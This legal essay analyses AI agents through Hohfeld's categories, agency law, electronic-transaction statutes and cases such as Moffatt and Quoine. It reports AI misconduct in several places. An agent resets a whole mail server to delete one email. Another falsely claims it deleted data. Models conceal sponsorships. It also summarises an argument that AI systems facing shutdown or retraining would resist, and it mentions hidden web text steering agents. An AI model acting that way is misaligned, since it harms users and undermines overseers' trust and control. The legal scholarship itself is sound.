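The comparison with a ship is imperfect because a ship exists only once and can be sold. Seizing one copy of a program leaves the other copies available, so a claimant would need to seize the agent's bank account, cryptocurrency or prepaid computing time. *Law-Following AI* also says that proceedings against a thing really concern relations between humans and that thing. On that view, a court could seize an ownerless agent's account without first deciding that the agent had a duty.

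### Would rights make powerful AI safer?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that duties cannot come before rights. They consider future systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and have goals somewhat different from ours. They would give such systems rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, whether or not the systems are conscious.

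Under current law, the company that builds an AI agent owns it. If the agent's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, it is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so the company has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it. Either would prevent the agent from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Its resistance gives humans a stronger reason to act against it.

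Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. To illustrate with numbers that are not theirs, suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. A side that attacks therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack, and each gets 1.

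Threatening the AI with punishment does little to change its behavior, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be shut down also fails, because it makes one side better off only by making the other worse off, and humans cannot credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI becomes more capable. A contract not to destroy each other would not work either, because a party destroyed in a breach could not sue.

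Small contracts are easier to enforce. Humans might trade computing power for a cure for one type of cancer, then make another bargain. Suppose trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, raising it to 6. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 4, so keeping the peace with one is now better. But if one side attacks, the other still does better by attacking too than by doing nothing, so in this simple version each side must also expect the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein say these rights are no panacea, but they regard them as a prerequisite for duties, because an AI that has property and profitable contracts has something to lose.

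The argument depends on trade remaining worth more than conquest. Some commentators expect human labour to lose all its value as AI improves. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans may keep a comparative advantage, meaning that an AI can gain by leaving some tasks to humans even if it is better at all of them. This shows that trade can be better than having no dealings at all, but not that it is better than seizing the other side's land, power stations and chips. The argument therefore seems most persuasive while neither side could win without heavy losses.

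Critics fear that the rights themselves would help an AI win. AI Frontiers, which opposes the state bans, accepts that a capable AI could use property, contracts and companies to accumulate wealth and political power, though a sufficiently powerful one might do this without legal status. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call personhood for today's leading AI systems unjustified and disastrous.

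Other arguments for AI rights have nothing to do with avoiding war. Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, set out four that don't require sentience or consciousness:

- The derivative argument tests whether the legal and moral foundations of agency law apply to AI agents.
- The diffusion argument starts from how deeply agents are embedded in social life, which creates pressure to fit their actions into existing frameworks of responsibility.
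- The distinction argument looks for capacities that justify rights independently, such as helping large groups to coordinate.
- The devolution argument treats rights as a counterweight to the power that companies have over AI systems.

These arguments support different Hohfeldian positions. Agency law mainly suggests powers, since a legal agent can change a principal's legal position. The diffusion argument seems to support duties at least as well as claims. The devolution argument requires an immunity, because a company that could cancel the AI's rights would face no counterweight. Su and Teo also address the objection that legal duties alone could achieve the same regulatory goals. That objection looks strong against diffusion but much weaker against devolution, since imposing duties on the AI would leave the company's power unchanged.

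### What an immunity would take from the developer

In Hohfeld's scheme, a "right not to be deleted" is usually a claim rather than an immunity. Deleting software is an act, so a law against it would replace the developer's privilege to delete the AI with a duty not to. The same goes for suspending or retraining the AI. An immunity protects a legal position from being changed, so if an AI had one, the developer might lose the power to sell the AI, cancel its contracts or take the money in its account.

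Deletion could still have legal effects. If an AI's debts lapsed on deletion, a developer could delete it to wipe them out. A rule that preserved the debts and appointed someone to pay them from the AI's assets would prevent this, which might matter more to a creditor such as the hotel than to any AI.

Kurki's discussion of AI-run companies shows how much can depend on an immunity against revocation. Suppose a bank puts an AI in charge of a subsidiary and keeps the right to end the arrangement. The AI may decide whether to sue over a debt, and the subsidiary has duties separate from the bank's. Kurki still regards the subsidiary as a *peculium* and an extension of the bank, because the bank can revoke the arrangement at any time.

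The legal scholar Shawn Bayern describes a way to remove that last power. A founder sets up an American limited liability company, commits it to taking whatever legal actions a piece of software determines, and then withdraws. A model statute lets such a company exist without members for up to 90 days, and Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit. Kurki doesn't vouch for this reading of American law, but thinks that if it worked, the AI would be a legal person. Nobody would have the power to take the company back. If a programming error then led the AI to harm everyone, including its founder, Kurki thinks the law would probably be making a moral mistake by continuing to protect the AI.

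*Law-Following AI* would not require developers to give up any of this control. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would require them to give up some, because an AI has little reason to keep the peace if its developer can confiscate its property. Retraining is the difficult case, because a developer that may not take the AI's money but may retrain it freely could train it to give the money away.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach to immunity. It describes a registration system that attaches every obligation to a legal person and does not register an agent set up to act on its own behalf. An agent that loses contact with its principal loses its authority when its credential expires, or earlier if it goes too long without reporting back. After that, no system that applies the scheme will deal with the agent. The proposal leaves open whether the law should ever recognise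 such an agent as a person.

### Acting for somebody else

An AI agent can change another party's legal position without being a legal person, as the Roman slave did. Kurki distinguishes two arrangements, using the example of a bank whose software trades shares. If the software is a tool, every trade it makes, however foolish, binds the bank. If it is a representative, the bank need not be bound by trades outside the software's authority. The software would need to own assets only if the law also made it liable to the other trader for exceeding its authority. American law does not currently treat software as a legal agent, so contract law determines when the software's messages bind the user.

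One can also doubt that the software holds the power at all. Bayern notes that a contract can make an obligation depend on the temperature on a given day or the behaviour of a dog. Nobody thinks the dog has a legal power. By the same reasoning, a user and a hotel could agree that a room is booked whenever the agent sends a confirmation, and both powers would belong to them. But a confirmation, unlike the weather, has hardly any purpose except to create a contract. On Raz's narrower account of powers, sending one therefore looks much more like exercising a power, though it must still be decided whose power it is.

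In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to humans without changing the system's legal status. They separate three questions: what legal status an AI has, whose conduct its behaviour counts as, and how to govern it. They reject personhood for AI systems and treat them as "non-personal agents" whose conduct belongs to identifiable human principals under existing doctrines on agency, employers, electronic contracting and companies. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl also hold that humans should remain responsible.

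O'Keefe's point about *respondeat superior* is a difficulty for this view, because the doctrine requires a tort by the employee. Gervais and Nay can reply that the law has never treated intent as simply what is in someone's mind. Courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it, so they could do the same for software and attribute the resulting intent to a company. This would modestly extend what courts already do with corporations, and it would give claimants a defendant with money. It works less well when the agent's principal has vanished, because there is no one to whom courts can attribute the intent. The remaining options are to seize whatever the agent controls, as the ship analogy suggests, or to shut the agent out, as the registration system suggests.

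### Which copy holds the duty?

A court cannot enforce a duty against an AI agent without knowing which piece of software has it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, opens with an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to optimise a network. It is unclear whether these are one agent or seventeen. The authors suggest counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but they acknowledge that this is hard to apply. Instances are easy to copy and may exist for only one task, and different models may coordinate with each other. Nobody can read beliefs and desires from a model's weights, so they have to be inferred from behaviour.

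Suppose the hotel agent also started seventeen instances, and one of them booked the $540 room. If each instance is a separate holder, there are 21 parties, including the developer, deployer, user and hotel, and 210 pairs to analyse. The instance that made the booking may have disappeared before the user noticed the charge. If the holder is the model, a court order suspending it would stop agents that work for thousands of unrelated users. The holder could instead be the user's account, with its stored memory and settings. An account lasts longer than an instance, but the developer can replace the model behind it, and the new model may behave quite differently.

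Kurki's account of claims avoids some of these problems. He imagines a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript, with an AI as its only administrator. The AI holds claims only as administrator, in pursuit of a goal that humans chose, so it need not matter for its own sake. If the foundation's rules require the AI to be replaced every five years, the new one takes over the claims from the old one. The law then has to identify the office of administrator, which is much easier than working out how many minds there are.

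Registration would work similarly. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that, once general rules exist, states could use the United Nations framework on legal identity to register AI persons without incorporating each one. With a register, the user would know which entry to name in a complaint. But a penalty might not reach the software that caused the loss, since seventeen instances might share one entry. And if the deployer can start an identical copy under a new entry the same afternoon, disabling the original achieves very little.

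## When an AI agent makes a contract, who is bound?

To collect its $1,620, a hotel needs a person or company that owes it the money, whichever copy of a program made the booking. When one human books a room for another, agency law identifies who owes the money. Hohfeld described agency law in his own terms in the 1913 article.

### Agency as a grant of powers

Lawyers of Hohfeld's day explained agency with a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. Hohfeld thought this metaphor obscured the real relations. Creating an agency, he wrote, involves "the grant of legal powers to the so-called agent" and puts the principal under the correlative Hohfeldian liabilities. The principal already has a power to create agency powers and exercises it by appointing the agent. A landowner who appoints someone to sell one field gives up an immunity toward that person for that field, but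 keeps it toward everyone else who has no such power.

Hohfeld also called "authority" an "ambiguous and slippery" word, because people use it for what the principal told the agent, the power this creates, and the agent's privilege to use that power. An agent can have the power without the privilege, as in most disputes about overspending.

American courts usually rely for the modern rules on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the common law by judges, lawyers and scholars. An agent has *actual authority* to act if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, though UPS would have charged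 $100 and the postal service $75. The boss never mentioned couriers, so the assistant's authority depends on whether it was reasonable to think the boss would accept that choice. An assistant told to spend at most $300 a night could not reasonably think the boss would accept $540.

*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. A limit that the principal mentioned only to the agent doesn't defeat it. Suppose a human travel agent makes the hotel booking. The instruction creates Duty(agent, user, spend no more than $900), and by itself it leaves Immunity(user, agent, any debt above $900) in place. If the user has led the hotel to believe that the travel agent may book any room, the user loses the immunity but keeps the claim against the agent that matches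 the duty.

*Ratification* applies to contracts the agent had no authority to make. Under the Restatement, the principal can later adopt such a contract, either expressly or by conduct that reasonably implies consent, and the law then treats it as authorised from the start. The principal has a power, and the third party has a Hohfeldian liability until it withdraws. A principal who ratified without knowing the material facts can escape the ratification. The principal must also ratify the whole contract, so the user could not accept three nights at $300 a night and reject the other $240 a night.

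A principal can normally revoke an agent's actual authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. The main exceptions are powers given as security and certain voting proxies. Revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorised. Similarly, a principal's death ends actual authority only once the agent has notice of it, so a travel agent who hasn't heard that the client died can go on making authorised bookings.

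### What remains when the agent is software

According to a Restatement comment quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are at present instrumentalities of the people who use them. Powell emphasizes the words "at present", arguing that the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions and that the law should now accept autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency.

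The article on which the Restatement relied justified the exclusion on the grounds that a program owes no duties, has no will beyond its programming, cannot be sued and has no interests of its own. Better models may weaken the point about will, and perhaps the one about interests, but only a change in the law could make a program owe duties or answer a lawsuit. Powell has argued for changing the rule. Courts that apply the present rule have to decide how much of agency law can apply when the program is not legally an agent.

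| Rule | Positions when a human acts | When software acts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent has a power to bind the principal and a privilege to use it. | Nobody holds the power as agent. A court can still ask whether the instructions covered the booking. |
| Apparent authority | The agent has the power but may lack the privilege. | The reasoning survives, since it concerns the user's conduct and the hotel's belief. |
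| Ratification | The principal has a power to adopt the contract. | The result survives, because the user can agree to the booking directly. |
| Revocation | The principal has a power to end the agent's power. | The user can stop the software, but it is unclear who must receive notice. |
| Duty to obey limits | The principal has a claim against the agent. | The user has a claim only if a company owes the duty. |
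| Warranty of authority | The third party has a claim against an agent who lacked the power to bind the principal. | The hotel has a claim only if a company gave the warranty. |

Apparent authority needs some adjustment when the third party doesn't know an agent is involved. An agent that fills in the hotel's web form with the user's name and card may leave no sign that software was involved. The hotel then thinks the user is typing and has no belief about anybody's authority. Under an American Law Institute rule for a similar situation, a principal whose existence is concealed by a human agent cannot rely on private instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what the third party would reasonably have expected. The same reasoning applies to a booking in the user's own name, although the rule doesn't literally cover it.

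Estoppel is a closer fit. A person who carelessly lets another party believe that a transaction is on that person's account can be liable if the other party justifiably relies on that belief to its detriment. A hotel relies in this way when it turns away other guests. Neither rule requires a court to decide what the software believed.

### Statutes that treat software as a tool

American legislatures dealt with automated contracts before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says UETA applies to purchases by AI agents. The act calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", though such a program is not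 a legal agent. Utah's version, in the Utah Statutes (2000), allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract, and ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms. Under UETA, two electronic agents can also form a contract that no human has read.

UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments describe a person's electronic agent as a tool and count its acts as the person's own. They treat a computer that reorders stock automatically like an employee who types the employer's name on a purchase order. In Hohfeld's terms, the user has a power to make contracts and exercises it through the software. The software cannot exceed its power because nobody has granted it one.

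The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is similar but more cautious. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped form it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act leaves courts to decide when a program's action counts as a particular person's.

That question is difficult for a subscription agent. The reordering computer in the UETA comments belongs to the firm that programmed it, but the user in the hotel example neither programmed the agent nor runs it, so a court might treat it as the deployer's tool. The booking would then be the deployer's act and would bind the user only if the deployer had authority to make it. Agency law would apply again, with the deployer as the agent. A court would also have to decide whether a booking is still attributable to the user if a stranger's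 hidden text on a web page caused it.

UETA also has a rule on errors, but it doesn't help with the $540 room because the user's own side made the error. The rule covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. The individual can undo the transaction if the system gave no chance to correct the error, and if they report it promptly, return what they received and have had no benefit from it. Under the comments, an error by the user's own side is a system error, which is governed by the general law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The comments also anticipate programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

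### The international model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations commission that drafts trade laws for states to adopt (UNCITRAL, 2025), addresses subscription agents more directly. Its guide acknowledges that people now use systems that other companies design and operate to make contracts. Article 7 attributes an automated action to whomever the contracting parties' agreed procedure identifies. If they have no such procedure, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

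The guide's test is who has the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its parameters, who benefited, and what is usual in the trade. In the booking, the user set the ceiling and gets the room, while the deployer runs the software. I think this slightly favours treating the user as the contracting party.

An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. Under Article 8, the hotel may not rely on the booking if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. In Hohfeld's scheme, this gives the user an immunity against a contract that the software would otherwise have made for them. States can omit Article 8, and the parties can agree to exclude it.

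Under this test, a warning can count against the user who receives it. According to UNCITRAL, information available to the user about how a system works can be relevant to what the user should have expected. If the deployer's terms disclose that the agent sometimes exceeds budgets, the hotel can argue that the user should have expected a $540 room. The same disclosure may also help the deployer resist a claim for the $720.

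The model law has no force until a state enacts it. It also leaves agency law in place and does not cover the user's claims against the system's provider. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that a newer Commonwealth text is meant to make enactment easier.

### A chatbot's promise and a mistaken price

Two decisions, from Canada and Singapore, show how judges have handled these questions. The Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, began in 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly answered that a traveller could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal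 rejected this argument in 2024 and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had breached a duty to take care that its information was accurate. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket, though people often cite the case as showing that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. The difference could matter to a customer who would have paid the full fare anyway. Because that customer lost nothing by believing the chatbot, they would need to show that its promise was part of the contract to recover.

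*Quoine v. B2C2* was a contract dispute over trades made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it failed to update some login details, and its software lost access to outside market prices. The exchange then began closing customers' positions automatically by buying Ether at whatever price was on offer. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether when market data was missing. The program sold roughly 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin, about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible.

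The Singapore Court of Appeal held by four to one in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, and left damages to be assessed later. Quoine had argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew the buyers were mistaken. B2C2 had traded through a program, which has no knowledge of its own, so the majority asked what the programmer had known and intended. They found that he had not set the fallback price to exploit a mistake. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and would have allowed Quoine to reverse them.

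The majority's method suits a program that always does what its programmer wrote. Nobody wrote the number 540 into the booking agent, and the only relevant human instruction was to stay below 300. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence. While drafting the model law, UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a user's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

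### Who pays for the $540 room?

If $540 is the hotel's ordinary public rate and the agent entered the user's name and card, the user probably owes the hotel $1,620. In that case, the hotel had no reason to suspect a lower limit, so it reasonably believed the agent had authority to book. Apparent authority, the tool approach and article 8 all seem to lead to this result. The user would then have to seek the $720 excess from the deployer, and the success of that claim would depend on what duties the deployer owed the user. Payment law may separately cap a user's loss from unauthorised charges.

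The routes lead to different results if the hotel had some warning. Suppose the agent wrote "my client can pay up to $300 a night" and then accepted $540. A hotel dealing with a human agent could not reasonably believe the booking was authorised after reading that message, so there would be no apparent authority and no contract. Under the tool approach, the message and the acceptance are both the user's, so there is a contract, though the user may be able to cancel it for mistake because the hotel had reason to know something was wrong.

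The user might pay nothing under either agency law or the law of mistake. In agency law the user has an immunity and can ignore the bill, but under the law of mistake the user has a power to cancel the contract, which they have to use and may lose if they wait too long.

The outcome could also change if the hotel's pricing agent received the message about the $300 limit and no employee read it. A court following the majority in *Quoine* might look to what the people who set up the pricing agent knew, and they knew nothing about this guest. Under article 8, a court could find that the hotel should have known about the limit because it was in the hotel's own system. The article 8 answer seems better to me, because otherwise a hotel could avoid learning about any guest's limit by letting software read its messages.

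A hotel that hid instructions on its website for visiting agents to choose the most expensive room has a much weaker case that the user is bound. The hotel could not trace its belief in the agent's authority to anything the user did, and it would have caused the mistake itself.

A user's later conduct can bind them even if the original booking did not. A user who sees the price and stays for three nights has agreed to pay $1,620. The deployer may still be liable. Under the Restatement, a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss doesn't thereby release the agent. If a court applied the same rule to the deployer, a user could use a non-refundable room and still claim the $720 from the deployer.

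### Who replaces the human agent?

If the booking does not bind the user, the hotel may lose money. If it resells two of the nights but not the third, for example, it loses $540, less whatever it saves on cleaning. A human agent would often have to compensate the hotel for this loss. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* explains that anyone who purports to make a contract for another person implicitly warrants to the third party that they have authority to do so. Singapore Law Watch describes the same liability in Singapore. The hotel's claim is against the agent personally, but software has no legal duty to pay and no money of its own.

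Whether this leaves a gap depends on how a court classifies the booking:

- If the software is the user's tool, nobody purported to act for the user, so nobody gave a warranty. The hotel rarely needs one, because the booking normally binds the user.
- If the deployer is the legal agent and the software is its tool, the deployer gave the warranty and can pay the hotel.
- If a court treats the software itself as the agent, but not as a person, the user can escape an unauthorised booking and the hotel has nobody to sue on the warranty.

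The last option would be the worst for the hotel, because it keeps the rule that protects principals without the one that compensates third parties. Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, supports the second option, reasoning that it is the provider behind the code that can hold and exceed delegated authority. But a company becomes a legal agent only by agreeing to act for the user, and a deployer can write its terms to say that it only supplies software. If the deployer also advertised that it would book the user's holidays, a court would have to decide whether the terms outweigh that promise.

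Article 8 leaves a smaller gap. Under the Restatement, a third party loses the warranty claim if it actually knew that the agent had no authority, but a hotel that was merely careless could still sue a human agent. Under article 8, the careless hotel cannot rely on the booking and has no agent to sue, so it bears the loss.

Rasmusen (2004) observes that it is much easier to allocate the loss from a mistaken contract when the agent can bear it. If the agent can't, either the principal or the third party must. For an ordinary hotel booking, it seems better for the user to bear the loss, because the user picked the agent and could have given it a card with a $900 limit, while the hotel could not see the user's spending limit. This argument is much weaker if the hotel has been told the limit.

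### Should courts adapt agency law step by step?

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks courts can settle this question using existing law. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, written after the US Supreme Court's 2024 rulings on social media regulation, he argues that nobody could design a complete legal framework for AI agents in advance. Courts have applied agency law for centuries to people who do their jobs badly. One of his examples is a furniture mover who stops for packing tape, which the job requires, and a lottery ticket, which it doesn't, and hits somebody's car on the way. Courts already know how to decide whether the employer should pay in such a case.

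Ball would presume that AI models are tools and that users are responsible for what the models do. The presumption would no longer hold if a model "wildly violates" the scope of its job, as defined by the user agreement, the user's prompts and the company's standing instructions to the model. An agent asked to book a flight would be within scope if it used an airline's website, and far outside it if it kidnapped the chief executive's son and demanded tickets. Courts or arbitrators would decide the cases in between and adjust the rules over time. Ball presents the proposal as speculative.

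A price of $540 instead of $300 is probably not wild, so the user would remain responsible under this test. That result is sensible for the hotel's claim, but the test better suits a dispute between the user and the company, because the hotel has not seen the prompts, the user agreement or the standing instructions. If those documents could release the user, the hotel's payment would depend on terms it could not read. Courts adapting agency law would need to separate actual authority, which depends on such documents, from apparent authority, which does not.

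The objections to adapting agency law are mostly about control. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems but doubts that its usual solutions (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Cheong and colleagues add that the threat of liability cannot deter software because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, prefer to treat agency law as a list of harms to prevent by engineering. The interfaces that connect an agent to other systems can restrict what it can do. A payment interface that refused anything above $900 would have stopped the booking, regardless of the model's output.

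These are good reasons not to rely on agency law to control how AI agents behave, but weaker reasons to reject its rules on who owes the hotel money, since those rules can work without deterring the software. A court also still needs a rule for cases where the deployer forgot to install a spending block.

A more practical objection is that judges can only develop the law if disputes reach them. Few people will sue over $720, and many who do complain may have to go to private arbitration, which sets no precedent. *Moffatt* is famous partly because such decisions are rare, and the tribunal's rulings do not bind courts. Larger business disputes will produce more authoritative judgments, as *Quoine* did, but those disputes are between companies that can negotiate their own terms. A legislature could help consumers sooner with a short rule on who counts as the user of a subscription agent, and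 leave the rest to the courts.

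## What do developers and deployers owe the user, and each other?

A user who owes the hotel $1,620 will want the extra $720 back from whoever built or sold the booking agent. With a human travel agent, the user could rely on agency law, which makes every legal agent a *fiduciary*, meaning someone who must put another person's interests ahead of their own within the relationship. Software has no legal duties, so the user has to find a company that owes them one.

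### What a human agent owes, and what the principal owes in return

Under the Restatement, as Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents*, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. So it may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone but the principal. The agent must also follow lawful instructions, act with the care of a competent agent in the same line of work, and pass on facts the principal would want to know. If the instructions are vague, the agent sometimes has to ask what the principal wants.

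Under the Restatement, the principal also has duties to the agent. The principal must keep any contract with the agent, such as a promise to pay a fee, and must repay money spent within the agent's authority. The principal must also deal fairly, which includes warning the agent of risks it doesn't know about. A travel agent who was authorised to pay the hotel $900 and did so out of their own pocket could recover it from the traveller. An agent who paid $1,620 without authority would have to show that the payment benefited the traveller to recover it.

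The table shows which company could owe each duty when software does the work, but not whether current law imposes that duty on any company.

| Duty | In the hotel booking | Who could owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Don't choose a hotel because it pays a commission. | The deployer, and the developer for any preference it trains into the model |
| Obedience | Keep the price under $300 a night. | The deployer, which accepts the instruction |
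| Care | Check the price before paying. | Both companies, each for its own work |
| Disclosure | Tell the user that no room under $300 is left. | The deployer for this booking, and the developer for known faults in the model |
| The principal's duties | Pay the fee and repay authorised spending. | The user owes them to the deployer; nobody owes them to the software |

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, obedience, care and disclosure. Some of their evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues (2026), who documented an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Another agent told a researcher that it had deleted some names from memory, but the names were still in its current session. An impostor got administrator access from an agent by copying someone's display name in a new channel.

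These software failures are serious, but they don't determine who owes the duty. A courier firm owes its customers care even if its vans keep breaking down. Likewise, a deployer that owes the user a duty of care still owes it when the agent is unreliable, but breaches it more often.

Cheong and colleagues argue more convincingly that courts lack a standard for how much care an AI agent should take. Courts can compare a travel agent with other travel agents, using standards that licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurers have built up over decades. AI benchmarks rank models but don't show what a careful agent would do. Even without a general standard for models, though, a court could ask whether the deployer should have added a $900 price check.

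### Could a company be the user's legal agent?

A deployer would owe all these duties if it were the user's legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes this arrangement, with the customer as principal and the provider as agent, and reports that some providers' terms already mention an agency relationship. *Agents Aren't Agents* treats the service provider as the only plausible legal agent. The software cannot be the provider's *subagent* (someone an agent appoints to do part of the work), because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the agent who appointed it.

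In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that courts will impose a duty of loyalty on developers or deployers, because they think agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. This may overstate the requirement. According to a Restatement comment that Kolt quotes, control is always incomplete in practice because no agent is an automaton. A user who can set a price ceiling, add instructions and stop the task has about as much control over the booking as a traveller who uses a travel agent. Consent is still the harder problem, because the deployer may deny in its terms that it acts for the user.

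Even a deployer that accepts the role can reduce what it owes the user. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that a contract can modify fiduciary duties, and that users of large platforms routinely accept such terms without bargaining power. Legislatures have prevented this in some professions. California, for example, requires literary agents to have a licence and forbids them from splitting fees with employers. No comparable statute covers most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email.

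The developer is even harder to fit into agency law. If the deployer were the user's legal agent, the developer might be the deployer's subagent and owe the user loyalty directly. But a subagent takes on part of a task for a particular principal, while a developer that sells the same model to thousands of companies looks more like a supplier.

### A shopping agent that takes commissions

In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350 from a shop that has a deal with the company behind the agent, though another shop sells the identical model for $300. The phonograph has all the right features and is within budget, so the user has no obvious reason to complain.

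The article mentions an AI shopping service, Daydream, that takes a 20 percent commission. At that rate, the company would earn $70 on the phonograph. If it were the user's legal agent, the user could claim the $50 overpayment as compensation or make the company hand over its $70 profit. A disloyal agent may have to give up a secret profit even if the principal lost nothing, so the company would still be in breach if its partner had matched the $300 price.

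The user has the power to permit the commission. Under the Restatement, the user's consent counts only if the agent has disclosed the material facts and the consent covers a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction. A statement deep in the terms that the company sometimes earns money from partners is probably too vague.

A deployer can hide this kind of favouritism from the user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose hidden standing instructions and connected tools favour retailers that share revenue. Models may follow such instructions readily. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models ranked companies' instructions above the user's, and Desai and Riedl point out that this can conflict with loyalty to the user. Cheong and colleagues report that most of the 23 models tested by Wu and colleagues (2026)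 recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Models also concealed the sponsorship, and promoted payday loans when given standing instructions to do so.

Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced four earlier experiments with twelve models and found that adding about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's prompt removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs a policy response. The defence also assumes that the user reads the recommendations before buying, so it is much less useful with an agent that chooses and pays on its own.

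Outsiders have trouble detecting the bias too. People can scroll past a sponsored search result or block it, but in a conversation, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) explains, the same model answers the question, chooses the products and describes them. To detect bias, auditors need the model's objectives, constraints and logs. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which can buy goods from other companies' websites inside the Amazon app. They don't show that Amazon steers these purchases, but they object that shoppers can't know how the agent weighs Amazon's profits or advertising relationships against their interests.

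### Influence without a legal role

*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals", a term that covers both developers and deployers. These companies have persistent and extensive, though incomplete, influence over the agent, and users can hardly see it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers.

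An ordinary principal controls the agent and also has what Hohfeld called a liability, because the agent can bind the principal to contracts. A shadow principal influences which phonograph the agent buys, but the user has to pay for it. Lee argues that agency law has no adequate way to deal with such companies. According to The Regulatory Review, Lee would adapt existing fiduciary duties, including loyalty, to take account of them.

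Putting the duties on the software instead would achieve little, for reasons Kolt draws from economics as well as agency law. Economists study the *principal-agent problem*, in which someone hires an agent who knows more than they do and may want something different. Kolt's doubts about the usual remedies have several causes:

- **Incentives:** A share of the profits motivates people because they want money. Software doesn't want money by default, and training it to value its own resources would create the conflict of interest that the incentive should solve. Often the problem is also competence, since an agent that loses track of a price ceiling gains nothing from overspending.
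- **Monitoring:** People cannot follow every decision of an agent that works at great speed, and checking everything would remove the reason for delegating. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may make similar mistakes. Monitoring also only identifies problems and does not prevent them.
- **Enforcement:** Lawsuits don't deter software, and stopping an AI agent may be costly if a business depends on it.

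Most of these objections don't apply to a company, which wants money and can lose it. The main difficulty with a company is detection. Suppose a deployer takes a $70 commission on each of 10,000 sales, or $700,000 in total. If one buyer in a hundred finds out and recovers the $70, the deployer repays $7,000 and keeps $693,000. A duty of loyalty that depends on individual lawsuits would therefore be a weak deterrent, even if the rule were clear.

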